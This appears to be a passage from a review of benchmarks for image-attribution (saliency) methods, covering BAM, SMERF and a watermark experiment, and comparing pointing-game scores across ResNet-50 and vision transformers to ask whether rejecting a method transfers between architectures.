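Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real photographs. They defend the benchmark as an easy test, and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too.

SMERF gives this argument some support. The methods that did badly on its simple rules also did badly on the complex ones. Good results on the simple rules were much less informative, since most of the methods that achieved them did much worse on the complex ones.

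Li and colleagues show that an attribution method can do well on altered pictures but poorly on the originals. They added a square watermark indicating the class to each picture in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They also designed a dummy attribution method, Rect, that exploits the watermark's square shape. Rect beat Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP in a deletion test on the watermarked pictures but came last on the original photographs. Exploiting a fixed shape wouldn't work on BAM, whose objects vary in shape, but a method could still work better on pasted objects than on ordinary scenes.

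The argument about failure is weaker when two tests are difficult in different ways. Integrated gradients does badly on BAM and comparatively well in SMERF, so neither test is simply an easier version of the other. Some failures on BAM may also come from possible flaws in its ground truth or from the choice of threshold. A weak score may only mean that other methods scored higher, which isn't a reason to reject a method.

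BAM is more useful for rejecting saliency methods than for certifying them. One clear failure shows that a method's maps can mislead people about what a network uses, but no number of passes can rule that out. The case for rejection is strongest for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed across BAM's dog series and changed the least between the normal and spurious models of Adebayo and colleagues.

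### Does a rejection apply to other architectures?

A method that fails on BAM's ResNet-50s may still work on another architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* measured how similarly attribution methods rank across eight networks, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention.

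The rankings come from the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. A random pixel falls inside the box about 61% of the time.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
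| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50 but does worse than random guessing on EfficientViT-B2. RISE rises from a tie for last among eleven methods on ResNet-50 to a tie for second on EfficientViT-B1, so someone who rejected it because of its ResNet-50 result would miss one of the better methods for that transformer.

This is only indirect evidence about BAM, because the pointing game tests location. The box is also easy to hit. When the researchers measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, no method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network. The networks differ in size as well as design, so architecture may not explain all of the differences.

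Guided backpropagation fails because it discards negative values at each ReLU, so it probably fails on other networks with ReLUs too. Many transformers don't use ReLUs, though, so anyone applying the method to them would first have to decide what it should discard.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated BAM's scores on a vision transformer. Until one does, a poor BAM score is a reason to test a saliency method on a transformer before using it there, but not enough to rule out the method.
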